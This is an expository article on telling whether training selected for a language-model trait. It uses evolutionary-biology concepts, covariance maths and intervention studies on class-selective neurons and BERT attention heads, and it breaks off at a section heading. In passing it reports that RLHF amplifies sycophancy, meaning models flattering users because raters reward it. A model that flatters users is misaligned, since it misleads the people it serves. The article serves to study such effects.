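# How researchers tell whether training selected for a model's trait

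## What it means for training to select a trait, and what else can produce one

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developers choose the architecture, data and training objectives, but they do not program its behaviour directly. Finished models regularly show properties that nobody specified, such as a tendency to flatter the user, a favourite turn of phrase, or a cluster of artificial neurons that responds to one kind of input. A *trait* is any measurable property of this kind, in either the model's outputs or its internal structure.

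Training is a process of optimisation, so models often have a trait because training favoured it. But a trait may also be a side effect of something else that training favoured, a remnant of an earlier phase of training, or a habit copied from the text the model learned from, and sometimes the test that revealed a trait also produced it. The cause affects what developers can do about the trait. If human raters rewarded flattery, developers can change how they collect ratings, but new rating instructions don't address the source if the model picked up flattery from ordinary text before any rater saw its answers. Evolutionary biologists have argued over the equivalent question about organisms for about half a century, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

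### The stages of training

In *pretraining*, the network starts with random values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. It receives passages of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The *loss* measures how low a probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, then adjusts them all slightly in those directions. After very many steps, the result is a *base model*, which will continue almost any text in a similar style but does not reliably answer questions.

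*Fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers. The model learns to imitate the answers.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers without being given the right one. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the *reward*, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a *reward model*, a second network that developers have trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Training with this second kind of score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together make up *post-training*, which turns a base model into an assistant. Developers save copies of the model during training, called *checkpoints*.

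### Selection with and without a population

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection closely. Given one prompt, the model can produce many different answers, the answers earn different rewards, and the update shifts probability towards the ones that earned more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the idealised version of this an exact form. They start from a standard objective: raise the reward, but pay a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by an exponential function of its reward:

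$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of optimisation; $Z_\beta(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. When $\beta = 1$ and one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7. An answer to which the base model gives zero probability stays at zero, so this reweighting can amplify what the model already produces but cannot add new answers.

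*Best-of-N* is an even plainer case of selection. The model samples N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. This filters a population of candidates without changing any parameters.

The formula assumes that the algorithm can set the probabilities for each prompt freely and independently of other prompts. Real training adjusts one set of parameters that all prompts share. Shapira and colleagues note that the usual algorithms are designed to approximate the formula when they run near convergence on a sufficiently flexible network. The difference between real training and the formula makes several of the rival causes below possible.

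Gradient descent on a loss fits the idea of selection more loosely. Pretraining updates a single network, and nothing in it reproduces or dies out. The text supplies the correct token, and the update raises that token's probability directly, without comparing sampled answers. The gradient takes the place of differential survival. If slightly strengthening some internal structure would lower the loss, the next step tends to strengthen it.

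The resemblance is still more than a figure of speech. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes one step of change, for evolution and for learning algorithms alike, as

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

where $\theta$ stands for the traits or parameters. The force $f$ is the slope of performance, $M$ rescales the step in different directions, $b$ collects influences such as momentum, and $\xi$ is noise with an average of zero. Frank derives this from the Price equation, an accounting identity for change in a population average. In a population, $M$ is the covariance matrix of the traits across individuals and $f$ holds the regression slopes of fitness on each trait. As the individuals become more and more alike, the regression slopes turn into ordinary gradients, and what remains is an update to one set of parameters. So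 the mathematics survives the loss of the population. It is a way of dividing up change, though, and Frank is explicit that the law is no empirical hypothesis; writing an update in this form does not establish that any particular trait spread for any particular reason.

*Training selection* can cover both situations if it means the process by which training makes a trait more common or stronger because the trait is associated with lower loss or higher reward. This definition leaves open whether the trait caused the lower loss or higher reward.

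### Intended, rewarded, or along for the ride

Suppose that after reinforcement learning a model often brings mythical creatures into its explanations. One possible claim is that the developers wanted creatures. Supporting it would require an instruction to the raters, a scoring rule, or some other trace of a decision. A second claim is that creatures earned reward, meaning that the scoring procedure gave an answer a higher score because it contained a creature. This could happen against the developers' wishes, for instance if raters found the creatures charming. A third, weaker claim is that creatures accompanied whatever did earn reward, which requires only that high-scoring answers contain creatures more often than low-scoring ones. Evidence for this weaker claim is easy to get and easy to misreport as support for a stronger one. Developers may also want something they don't reward, for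 instance if they want accurate citations but set up a reward that tracks only whether citations look accurate.

The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced the standard terms in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. As he restates them in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), there is selection *of* a trait when individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it, and selection *for* a trait when having it causes better survival and reproduction. He illustrates the distinction with a sorting toy. In the version he quotes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, somebody tips a mixed batch of marbles through a filter with round holes, and all the round marbles happen to be red. The toy selects for roundness, but only red marbles come out because all the round ones in this batch are red.

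Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, describes the biological counterpart. Hearts both pump blood and make thumping noises, so if animals with hearts outlive animals without them, both traits spread. There is selection for pumping, because it helps the animals survive, but only selection of thumping, because it accompanies pumping. Geneticists call this hitchhiking when a neutral or harmful gene spreads because it sits close to an advantageous one on the chromosome. In models, a trait was *selected for* if it spread because the trait itself lowered the loss or raised the reward, whether or not anyone intended it. A *hitchhiking trait* spreads because it occurs together with something rewarded, but does not itself improve the loss or reward.

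Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked this distinction in *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They argued that if two traits always occur together, a mindless process cannot favour one over the other, so there is no fact about which of them it selected for. Sober replies that selection-for is an ordinary causal relation that experiments can uncover. An experimenter could stop a heart from pumping but let it keep thumping, or muffle the sound but let it keep pumping, and see which animals suffer. When two genes are perfectly correlated, geneticists can disable each one separately, and then both.

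The blog post *Does teleology hang on in Venice?* (2010) raises a different doubt, arguing that no observer-independent line divides the two kinds of selection. Every physical difference makes some causal difference, and biologists almost never have the complete information they would need to know which ones counted. This is a fair objection about evidence, but it is weaker for training than for evolution. Nobody can rerun the life of an ancestral animal, but anyone with a copy of a reward model can score an answer, remove the creature from it, and score it again. If a company keeps its reward model private, outsiders can't run this test and are limited in roughly the same way as biologists.

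Training also differs from evolution in that the developers who run it have intentions. Readers can therefore easily mistake "training selected for agreement" for "the company wanted agreement". The phrase "selection for pumping" is unlikely to mislead a biologist for long, because nature has no plans.

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) gives the best-known analogy for a by-product. A dome that rests on rounded arches leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between the arches. The builders of St Mark's in Venice could not have mounted the dome without these spaces, but each one holds a mosaic that fits so well that a visitor might think the space was made for it. The paper criticizes the habit of dividing an organism into separate traits and inventing a use for each, and warns that "plausible stories can always be told." A trait's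 present use does not establish its origin. *Tyrannosaurus* no doubt used its small front legs for something, but they were reduced versions of its ancestors' longer limbs, and the reduction may have been a correlate of growth elsewhere in the body.

Biologists still test such cases. One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was the human chin, and Nautilus reported in *Chins* (2026) on a *PLOS One* study that compared three explanations for it: direct selection, random drift, and selection on other parts of the skull, with the chin as a by-product. The study found signs of direct selection on parts of the skull, but the by-product explanation better fitted the traits specific to the chin region.

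### The covariance rule

How fast a trait spreads under reinforcement learning depends, to a first approximation, on a single quantity. Shapira and colleagues show that when optimisation is weak,

$$\text{change in the trait's frequency} \approx \beta \times \mathrm{Cov}(\text{trait}, \text{reward})$$

with the covariance taken over the base model's answers to one prompt. (It follows from replacing the exponential in the earlier formula with its first two terms.) For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it, where $p$ is the trait's starting frequency. Two things must therefore be present before selection can act. The trait has to vary, since a trait found in all answers or in none makes the first factor zero, and its presence has to go with a different reward.

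In a simple example, a model gives 100 answers to one prompt. Fifty are vivid and get a reward of 1, and the other fifty are plain and get 0. Twenty of the vivid answers mention a creature, and none of the plain ones do. The frequency of creature mentions, $p$, is therefore 0.2, and $p(1-p)$ is 0.16. Answers with a creature have an average reward of 1, while the other eighty average 30/80, or 0.375. The gap is 0.625, so the covariance between mentioning a creature and reward is 0.16 × 0.625 = 0.10. At strength 1, the rule predicts that the share of answers mentioning a creature will rise from 20% to 30%.

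Exact reweighting gives nearly the same result. Each vivid answer now has a weight of about 2.718 and each plain answer a weight of 1, so creature answers make up (20 × 2.718) / (50 × 2.718 + 50), which is 29.2%. The approximation worsens as the pressure rises:

| Optimisation strength | Creature share, by the rule | Creature share, exact | Vivid share, exact | Creature share among vivid answers |
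|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 20% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 21.0% | 52.5% | 40% |
| 1 | 30% | 29.2% | 73.1% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 38.1% | 95.3% | 40% |

The exact figure cannot exceed 40%, because once nearly every answer is vivid, there is no variation in reward left to select on and the creature stops becoming more common. Strong optimisation can depart further from the rule when rewards are uneven. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can come to dominate, so strong optimisation can make a behaviour more common even when weak optimisation would reduce it.

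The right-hand column shows that, among vivid answers, those with a creature earn exactly the same reward as those without, and the share with a creature never changes. There was therefore selection of creatures but no selection for them. The covariance conceals this, and a researcher who knew only that answers with a creature averaged a reward of 1 and the rest 0.375 would have seen a large advantage for creatures.

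### Direct and indirect selection

Comparing similarly vivid answers is a small example of a method biologists have used for four decades. Lande and Arnold (1983) proposed it in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, in part as an answer to Gould and Lewontin, who had complained of invented stories. Lande and Arnold's answer was to measure the selection. Svensson (2023) explains in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* that field biologists before them had usually studied one trait at a time. Lande and Arnold ran a multiple regression of fitness on several traits at once. Each trait's coefficient, called its *selection gradient*, estimates how much fitness changes with that trait while the other measured traits stay fixed.

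For the hundred answers, the regression of reward on vividness and creatures gives a coefficient of 1 for vividness and 0 for creatures. The creature's covariance with reward then splits into two parts:

- a direct part, the variance of the creature trait times its own coefficient: 0.16 × 0 = 0
- an indirect part, the covariance of creatures with vividness times the coefficient of vividness: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10

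All of the predicted rise is indirect.

The two parts can have opposite signs. If the raters slightly dislike creatures, so that a vivid answer with one earns 0.8 instead of 1, the direct part becomes 0.16 × (−0.2) = −0.032. The indirect part remains 0.10, so the total is still positive at 0.068. Exact reweighting at strength 1 raises the share of creatures from 20% to 25.3% among all answers, but lowers it from 40% to 35.3% among vivid answers. The trait spreads even though it lowers reward, so someone who looked only at the overall share would wrongly conclude that the raters liked it.

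Lande and Arnold found opposing signs of this kind in insects that a storm had killed or spared on the shore of Lake Michigan. Svensson reports gradients of −0.74 for wing length and 0.58 for thorax size, measured as the change in relative fitness per standard deviation. The teaching text *Selection on multiple characters* notes that the average thorax size barely changed, although selection directly favoured a larger thorax.

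A regression can control only for traits that someone measured. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) note that it separates direct from indirect selection accurately only if it includes every correlated trait that is under selection. If vividness were missing from the data, the creature's coefficient would be 0.625. Svensson describes a similar problem in birds: males in good condition may both grow long tails and attract mates, so that tail length predicts mating success without causing it. The biologist Malte Andersson tested for a causal effect in the long-tailed widowbird by cutting and gluing tails, and found that males with lengthened tails did mate more. Prompts can also create a misleading correlation, since those about folklore might lead to both more creatures and higher scores. Taking the covariance within a single prompt removes this problem, but it doesn't control for other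 differences among answers to the same prompt.

Researchers can also hold too much fixed. Morrissey (2014), in *Selection and evolution of causally-covarying traits*, points out that if, for example, body shape affects survival only through running speed, a regression that includes speed will give shape a gradient of zero, even though shape is a cause of survival. In his data on 1,284 female Soay lambs from St Kilda, birth weight had very little direct effect on whether a lamb survived its first winter, but it affected the lamb's weight in August, which had a large effect on survival. Morrissey proposes a measure of the total causal effect and argues that this comes closest to what Sober meant by "selection for".

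His objection also applies to the creature example. The table fits two explanations equally well: the creatures merely appeared in answers that were vivid for other reasons, or they were what made those twenty answers vivid. In the second case, creatures did earn reward, by making answers vivid, even though their coefficient is zero. No further arithmetic on the hundred answers can decide between these explanations. A researcher would have to remove the creature from some answers, check whether they still read as vivid, and score them again, taking care that the edit doesn't also make them shorter or clumsier. This experiment would also be the only way to tell if every vivid answer had a creature and no plain one did, since there would be no vivid answers without creatures to compare. That is Fodor's case of two traits that always occur together.

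### What else can produce a trait

Hitchhiking, in which a trait spreads because it is linked to a rewarded one, is the rival explanation that the covariance rule makes easiest to see. The link may come from the data, as with the vivid answers, in which case a different set of examples would break it. Or it may come from how the network is built, as a spandrel comes from how a dome is built, in which case it will persist whatever the examples are. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra, a researcher who studies how language models develop during training, uses "spandrel" more broadly, for any structure that arises as a side effect of training and that the finished model does not need.

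A *leftover structure* is an internal structure that helped early in training and remains after it has stopped being useful. Saphra compares it to the human tailbone. Training selected for the trait earlier, so measuring its contribution to reward or loss today would miss that selection. Svensson complains of a similar neglect of history in biology, where one British tradition in behavioural ecology asks whether a trait is adaptive and tends to ignore how it arose. Saphra adds that other parts of the network may have become entangled with the leftover, so that removing it does damage even though the model no longer relies on it for anything.

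A trait can also be *inherited from pretraining*. People flatter one another in writing, and they write about dragons, so a model that imitates their text may do both before it receives any reward. In a strict sense pretraining selected for these habits, because predicting common phrases lowers the loss, but it would be false to say that the later reward produced them. Any claim that training selected for a trait therefore needs to name the stage. The natural check is to measure the trait in the base model under comparable conditions. If the trait is already there, the reward may still be partly responsible for it, since post-training may have raised its frequency from 5% of answers to 40%.

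An *optimiser artefact* is a change that comes from how the algorithm updates the model rather than from what the reward favours. Frank's equation shows where such changes can enter. Momentum keeps parameters moving in the direction of earlier steps. Regularisation, which many developers add to keep parameters small, changes them regardless of the effect on performance in a given batch. Rescaling makes some directions of change faster than others. In reinforcement learning, practitioners also cap the size of updates to keep training stable, and a cap can affect common and rare answers differently. If a trait appears under one algorithm but not another while the data and reward stay the same, the algorithm helped produce it.

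In *transfer*, a trait spreads from the setting where it was rewarded to settings where it wasn't. This happens because the model uses the same parameters in many settings. Rewarding vivid details such as dragons in stories changes parameters that the model also uses to explain tax law, so dragons may turn up in tax answers even though they were never rewarded there. A researcher who looked for the reward only in tax answers would not find it, because the trait was selected in stories.

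Chance can produce a trait. Developers start each training run from random parameter values and usually shuffle the data, and both depend on a number called the *random seed*. Two runs with the same data, reward and algorithm but different seeds produce somewhat different models. Gould and Lewontin listed the biological equivalent, the random fixation of gene variants, among the alternatives that their colleagues neglected. Researchers can check for chance by repeating the training with different seeds and counting how often the trait comes back. This takes little compute for small models, but almost no one has the resources to do it for the largest ones.

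The last rival explanation is that the test itself creates the behaviour it appears to measure. Gould and Lewontin describe an experiment in which David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked the dummy fiercely the first time and less on each later visit. Barash interpreted this as an adaptation, because a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid. But the same males had already met the dummy, and may have recognised it. Barash could have separated the two explanations by showing some males the dummy for the first time after laying, but he did not. A test of a language model can go wrong in similar ways, for instance when the scenario leaves only one sensible option, or when the wording prompts the answer that the experimenter is counting. Researchers can check for this by varying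 the test while keeping the model the same.

These causes can easily combine. A model might pick up references to creatures from its pretraining text, use them more often because reinforcement learning rewards vivid writing, and carry the habit over from stories to explanations. In that case no single cause explains the trait, and it is more useful to ask how much each one contributed and at which stage.

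### Kinds of evidence, and the prinia's egg

Saphra sorts the evidence that could decide such questions by how researchers obtain it. *Observational* evidence comes from looking at a single case, such as one model that has both the trait and some ability. *Correlational* evidence comes from natural variation across many cases, such as models that differ only in their random seed. *Causal* evidence comes from intervening. Saphra also separates evidence about a finished model from evidence about its development, which makes six categories in all.

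Her illustration is the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African bird whose eggs carry swirls and speckles that differ from one female to the next. European naturalists assumed that the markings were camouflage. Charles Swynnerton suggested instead that they worked like a watermark. The cuckoo finch lays its eggs in prinia nests, and a female who knows her own pattern can tell a stranger's egg from hers. The camouflage idea rested on casual observation of eggs. Evidence for Swynnerton's idea has since accumulated in several cells of the grid:

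| | At one moment | Across development |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | The markings look like camouflage (the early naturalists' evidence) | Birds in Africa and Australia, where brood parasites have a longer history, have more elaborate eggs than birds in Europe |
| Correlational | The parasites' favourite hosts have more individual markings than other nesting birds | No example given |
| Causal | No example given | Hosts that spread to islands without brood parasites gradually lose their intricate markings over the generations |

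Saphra's comparison between continents is the weaker evidence. It treats each continent as a checkpoint from a different moment in one arms race, although European birds are not an early stage of African ones and the continents differ in much besides their parasites. The island evidence is far better because it follows the same species before and after the suspected cause disappears, and the markings fade. It is still a natural experiment, though, so birds were not assigned to islands at random, and an island may lack predators as well as parasites.

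Researchers can easily fill the empty cells for models. A causal test on a finished model is an *ablation*, in which researchers disable part of the network and see what changes. Ablations and other findings about which parts produce a trait are called *mechanistic evidence*. For correlational evidence across development, researchers could train many runs with different seeds and check whether the runs that acquire the trait early also acquire the ability early. The strongest evidence comes from a *training intervention*, in which researchers change the data, the reward or the objective, train again, and compare the resulting models.

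The island experiment tests whether the parasite caused a trait in the eggs, whereas an ablation disables part of a network to test whether a trait affects the model's performance. A trait might matter greatly to performance today and have arisen for some other reason, as the mosaics in Venice suggest. To find out whether a reward selected for a trait, researchers have to remove the reward, just as the parasites were removed in the island experiment. When two traits are correlated, they have to remove only the reward for the trait they are testing. Removing all reward for vivid answers would make the creatures stop spreading whether they had earned reward themselves or had only accompanied vividness. A more informative run keeps the reward for vividness but stops creatures from affecting the score. If the creatures spread as fast as before, they were hitchhiking on vividness.

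## Class-selective neurons and grammar-tracking attention heads

Researchers have run training interventions on two internal structures that looked essential in finished models. The first is the *class-selective neuron*, which responds strongly to one kind of image and weakly to the rest. The second is the grammar-tracking attention head. *Attention heads* move information between words in a language model, and some specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Both structures occur in networks small enough to retrain many times. The class-selective neurons were largely dispensable in most of the network, but the grammar heads mattered more than a comparison of finished models had suggested.

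### Lowering and raising selectivity

An image classifier sorts pictures into fixed classes such as cats and lorries. Each layer of its network contains many units, and each unit's *activation* varies with the picture. Some units in the middle of the network respond almost only to cats, so the network may use them to recognise cats.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, scored each unit with a selectivity index:

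$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest} + \epsilon}$$

$\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, $\mu_{rest}$ is its average for all other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.3 on everything else scores 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. Scores range from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

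Earlier researchers had mostly tested such units by ablation, setting their activations to zero in a finished network, and their results conflicted. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed what the network was optimising:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. The researchers excluded the output layer, since it has to distinguish classes, and trained 20 networks with different random seeds at each setting. ResNet18, ResNet20 and VGG16 are standard image classifiers, and Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR10 are standard sets of small pictures.

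| Network and images | Reduction in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold (0.35 to 0.22) | Rises from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | About 3-fold (0.35 to 0.12) | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | About 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | About 20-fold | Falls by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 5-fold | Falls by 0.5% |
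| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 10-fold | Falls by about 1% |

Raising selectivity was far more harmful. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy significantly, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy fell to about 25%.

Penalizing selectivity in individual units might only hide it, because several units could jointly carry a "cat" signal that none of them shows alone. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks were not just spreading the same signal across units. In the final two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed.

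The table gives accuracy on new images, but gradient descent reduces the loss on the training images. A trait that helps a network fit its training set can spread even if it lowers accuracy on new images. The two-point gain in ResNet18 shows that the network acquires more selectivity than it needs to classify new images well, but it doesn't settle whether training selected for selectivity.

### A surge in the first epoch

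If the finished network can do without most of its selectivity, it is puzzling that selectivity appears at all. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason in the training history of a larger classifier, ResNet-50. They trained ten copies on ImageNet photographs for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, and measured selectivity at each epoch.

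Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. More frequent checkpoints show the rise after about 2,000 batches of images, roughly a fifth of the way through that epoch. Selectivity then fell over the next three to five epochs in the early and middle layers and settled at a lower level, but it stayed high in the last group of layers, next to the output.

Ranadive and colleagues then ablated the most selective units at different epochs. In the early and middle layers, this reduced accuracy more at the start of training than later, though the pattern was weak in one group of layers. Ablating randomly chosen units reduced accuracy by roughly the same amount throughout training. But random ablation did more harm than selective ablation at every epoch, so even early in training the selective units in these layers weren't the ones the network depended on most.

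For the training intervention, Ranadive and colleagues applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to only the early and middle layers, at a severe $\alpha = -20$. Networks penalized from the start had lower training and validation accuracy throughout. Networks penalized only after one or more epochs did almost as well as those with no penalty. They conclude that the selective neurons in these layers are vestigial, meaning that the network needed them only in the first epoch.

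The evidence that the neurons stop mattering is strong, because removing them later with a severe penalty barely hurts the network's performance. The evidence that they were needed early is weaker, because such a large penalty might disrupt an untrained network for reasons unrelated to selectivity. Each 0.1 of average selectivity adds 2 to the loss at this setting, while a network that guesses evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a classification loss of only about 6.9. With a weaker penalty, at $\alpha = -1$, it made no difference when the penalty began. Applying an equally severe penalty to an unrelated property from the start would show how much of the damage is specific to selectivity.

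The damage was also reversible. When Ranadive and colleagues applied the penalty for the first four epochs and then removed it, the network caught up by about epoch 20. The surge in selectivity might have happened late, after the penalty was removed, so selectivity could still be a necessary stage.

Ranadive and colleagues tentatively attribute the surge to ResNets' *skip connections*, which carry a layer's output past the next layer unchanged. Early in training, the representations in the first and last layers are very similar, which suggests that the whole network behaves almost like a single linear function. Later layers could then use class signals from early layers directly, as a crude shortcut to the answer. If so, gradient descent favoured selective neurons because they lowered the loss at that point in training. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established this mechanism.

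A moderate penalty on selectivity improved performance in ResNet18, but not in ResNet20, VGG16 or ResNet-50. Later summaries have simplified this result. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra said that performance improves when researchers prevent selective neurons from developing. Selective neurons are also not vestigial everywhere, since ablating those in ResNet-50's last group of layers did more damage throughout training than ablating random neurons. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar result in an audio model, where disabling 26 neurons associated with classical music and jazz harmed genre classification more than disabling random ones.

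### Attention heads that follow grammar

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a *masked language model*. Training hides about 15% of the tokens in a passage and rewards the network for predicting them from the words on both sides. For each word, an attention head computes weights that control how much information flows from each word in the passage.

Linguists describe a sentence as a tree of dependencies in which each word attaches to a parent. In "the bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" attaches to "nests" and "nests" attaches to "builds". Researchers had noticed that some heads in BERT-like models place their largest weights along such links. One head might connect adjectives to their nouns while another connects verbs to their objects. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, call this specialisation syntactic attention structure, and score it by treating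 each head as a crude parser. For word $x_i$, head $h$ in layer $l$ picks out

$$f_{h,l}(x_i) = \arg\max_{x_j}\ \max\left(\alpha_{ij}^{(h,l)},\ \alpha_{ji}^{(h,l)}\right)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. In plain terms, the head's guess is the word with the strongest attention link to $x_i$ in either direction. For each type of relation, Chen and colleagues keep the head that guesses best, then calculate the share of words for which these chosen heads find the right parent. This share is the *unlabeled attachment score*, and they computed it on 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents with known parses.

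The researchers measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a collection of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

If the heads produce grammatical ability, models with a higher attachment score might do better on BLiMP. Chen and colleagues checked 25 publicly released BERT models that differ only in their random seed, and found no significant correlation between the attachment score and either BLiMP accuracy or loss. But correlation is a weak test here. Checkpoints exist for five of the 25 models, and all five show the same sharp rise in attachment score early in training. If every model has the structure, there is little variation to compare, just as selection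 cannot favor a trait that every answer contains.

Chen and colleagues then trained their own BERT models with three seeds and tracked them during training. The loss falls steeply at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps, and the attachment score jumps as this fall begins. The score then levels off while the loss keeps dropping, and soon afterwards BLiMP accuracy starts to climb quickly. The researchers defined an onset as the point where a curve's slope increases most, to avoid judging it by eye. The jumps remained when they replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, so a scoring threshold did not create them.

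The heads appeared before grammar scores rose, so better grammar did not produce them. A common cause could still have affected attention first and test scores slightly later. The average score also hides variation, since accuracy on some BLiMP tests dipped when the attention structure appeared. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, found the same problem in other language models, where the curves for individual grammatical phenomena can be S-shaped, U-shaped or erratic.

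### Promoting and suppressing the structure

Chen and colleagues next intervened during training by adding a term to BERT's usual loss, $L_{MLM}$:

$$\text{loss} = L_{MLM} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j) \in D} \left(A_{ij} + A_{ji}\right)$$

$D$ is the set of word pairs that an automatic parse of the sentence links as parent and dependent. For each pair, $A_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight that any head in any layer gives the link in one direction, and $A_{ji}$ is the largest in the other. A positive $\lambda$ penalises these weights, which suppresses the structure, while a negative $\lambda$ promotes it. Sober's imagined experiment on the heart, which muffles the thump but leaves the pumping, likewise interferes with a trait to see whether performance suffers.

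The researchers compared ordinary training with three variants: promotion throughout, suppression throughout, and suppression for only the first 3,000 steps. They measured loss, BLiMP scores, and scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which they fine-tuned each model. The values are averages over three seeds, and a lower loss is better.

| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps | GLUE, 100,000 steps | GLUE, 300,000 steps |
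|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted | 2.39 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Suppressed | 2.02 | 1.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Under constant suppression, neither the jump in attachment score nor the later jump in accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammatical ability, clearly occurred. The models still beat chance on BLiMP, and by 300,000 steps they had almost caught up on GLUE. When the researchers shifted the onset of the structure to other points in training, the gain in grammatical ability still followed it. This is harder to explain as a coincidence of timing than the original sequence.

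Suppressing the structure also revealed a competing strategy. At around 6,000 steps, well before the structure normally appears, the suppressed models' loss began to fall faster, and for a while they outperformed both the ordinary and the promoted models. Chen and colleagues argue that this alternative strategy relies on the general content of a long passage instead of on nearby grammar. As evidence, they found that the suppressed models improved at filling gaps when given long stretches of text before they improved with shorter ones.

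Because the alternative strategy helped early in training, the researchers tried suppressing the structure briefly and then allowing it. When they stopped suppressing it at 3,000 steps, the structure appeared sooner and its jump was larger. At 100,000 steps, this model had a slightly but significantly lower loss than ordinary BERT, but the advantage was gone by 300,000 steps. If suppression continued well past the onset of the alternative strategy, the jump never occurred. The worst models were those where suppression ended during the transition, at around 6,000 steps.

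### What the penalty removes

The added term affects more than an internal pattern, because Transformers such as BERT use attention to pass information between words. A verb has to match its subject in number, and penalising attention between them obstructs the most direct route for that information. If the model's grammar then gets worse, the specialised heads may have been essential, or the model may just have lost a convenient channel that another arrangement of heads could have used equally well.

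A further complication is that grammatically related words are often neighbours. Saphra points out in *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient (2023), that a model may link "football" and "match" only because they often occur together, without representing their grammatical relation. A penalty on grammatical links therefore also discourages attention to adjacent words in general. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that the suppressed models attended much less to nearby words, and their paper compares early suppression to treating a passage as an unordered bag of words. A model that attends little to nearby words would do badly on BLiMP whether or not grammar-tracking heads mattered in themselves.

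The paper acknowledges that the penalty might affect a related factor, and limits its claim to the structure "or a closely related structural pattern". The timing results support that cautious version. Researchers could go further by penalising attention between words that are equally close together but grammatically unrelated. If BLiMP accuracy fell just as much, the loss of local context would explain the damage. If it stayed near 0.75, the case for the grammatical heads would be much stronger.

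### Whether an early favourite can be worse in the end

In principle, a structure that is quick to learn can take hold during training before a better but slower one has developed. This is because each step of gradient descent lowers the loss from the current parameters, without comparing where two routes would lead 100,000 steps later. Researchers call the general tendency to learn simple patterns first *simplicity bias*, and Chen and colleagues present the grammar heads as an example.

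Their final losses do not support the strongest version of that reading. BERT with the structure reached a loss of 1.55, while BERT under constant suppression reached 1.76. The competing strategy was faster in the first several thousand steps but worse at the end, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the structure had blocked a better strategy. Brief suppression shows only that acquiring the structure slightly later can speed up training. Too much of the structure is also harmful, since the promoted models' loss stayed far above the ordinary model's even though their grammar was at least as good.

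Class selectivity is a better candidate. ResNet18 ends ordinary training with an average selectivity of 0.35, although it would classify new images more accurately at 0.22. Leavitt and Morcos did not trace when the extra selectivity arose. Ranadive and colleagues did trace when selectivity arose, but in ResNet-50, where they found that suppressing it did not improve accuracy. Nobody has yet shown both an early surge in selectivity and a lasting loss of accuracy in the same network.

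### Why ablating a finished model can mislead

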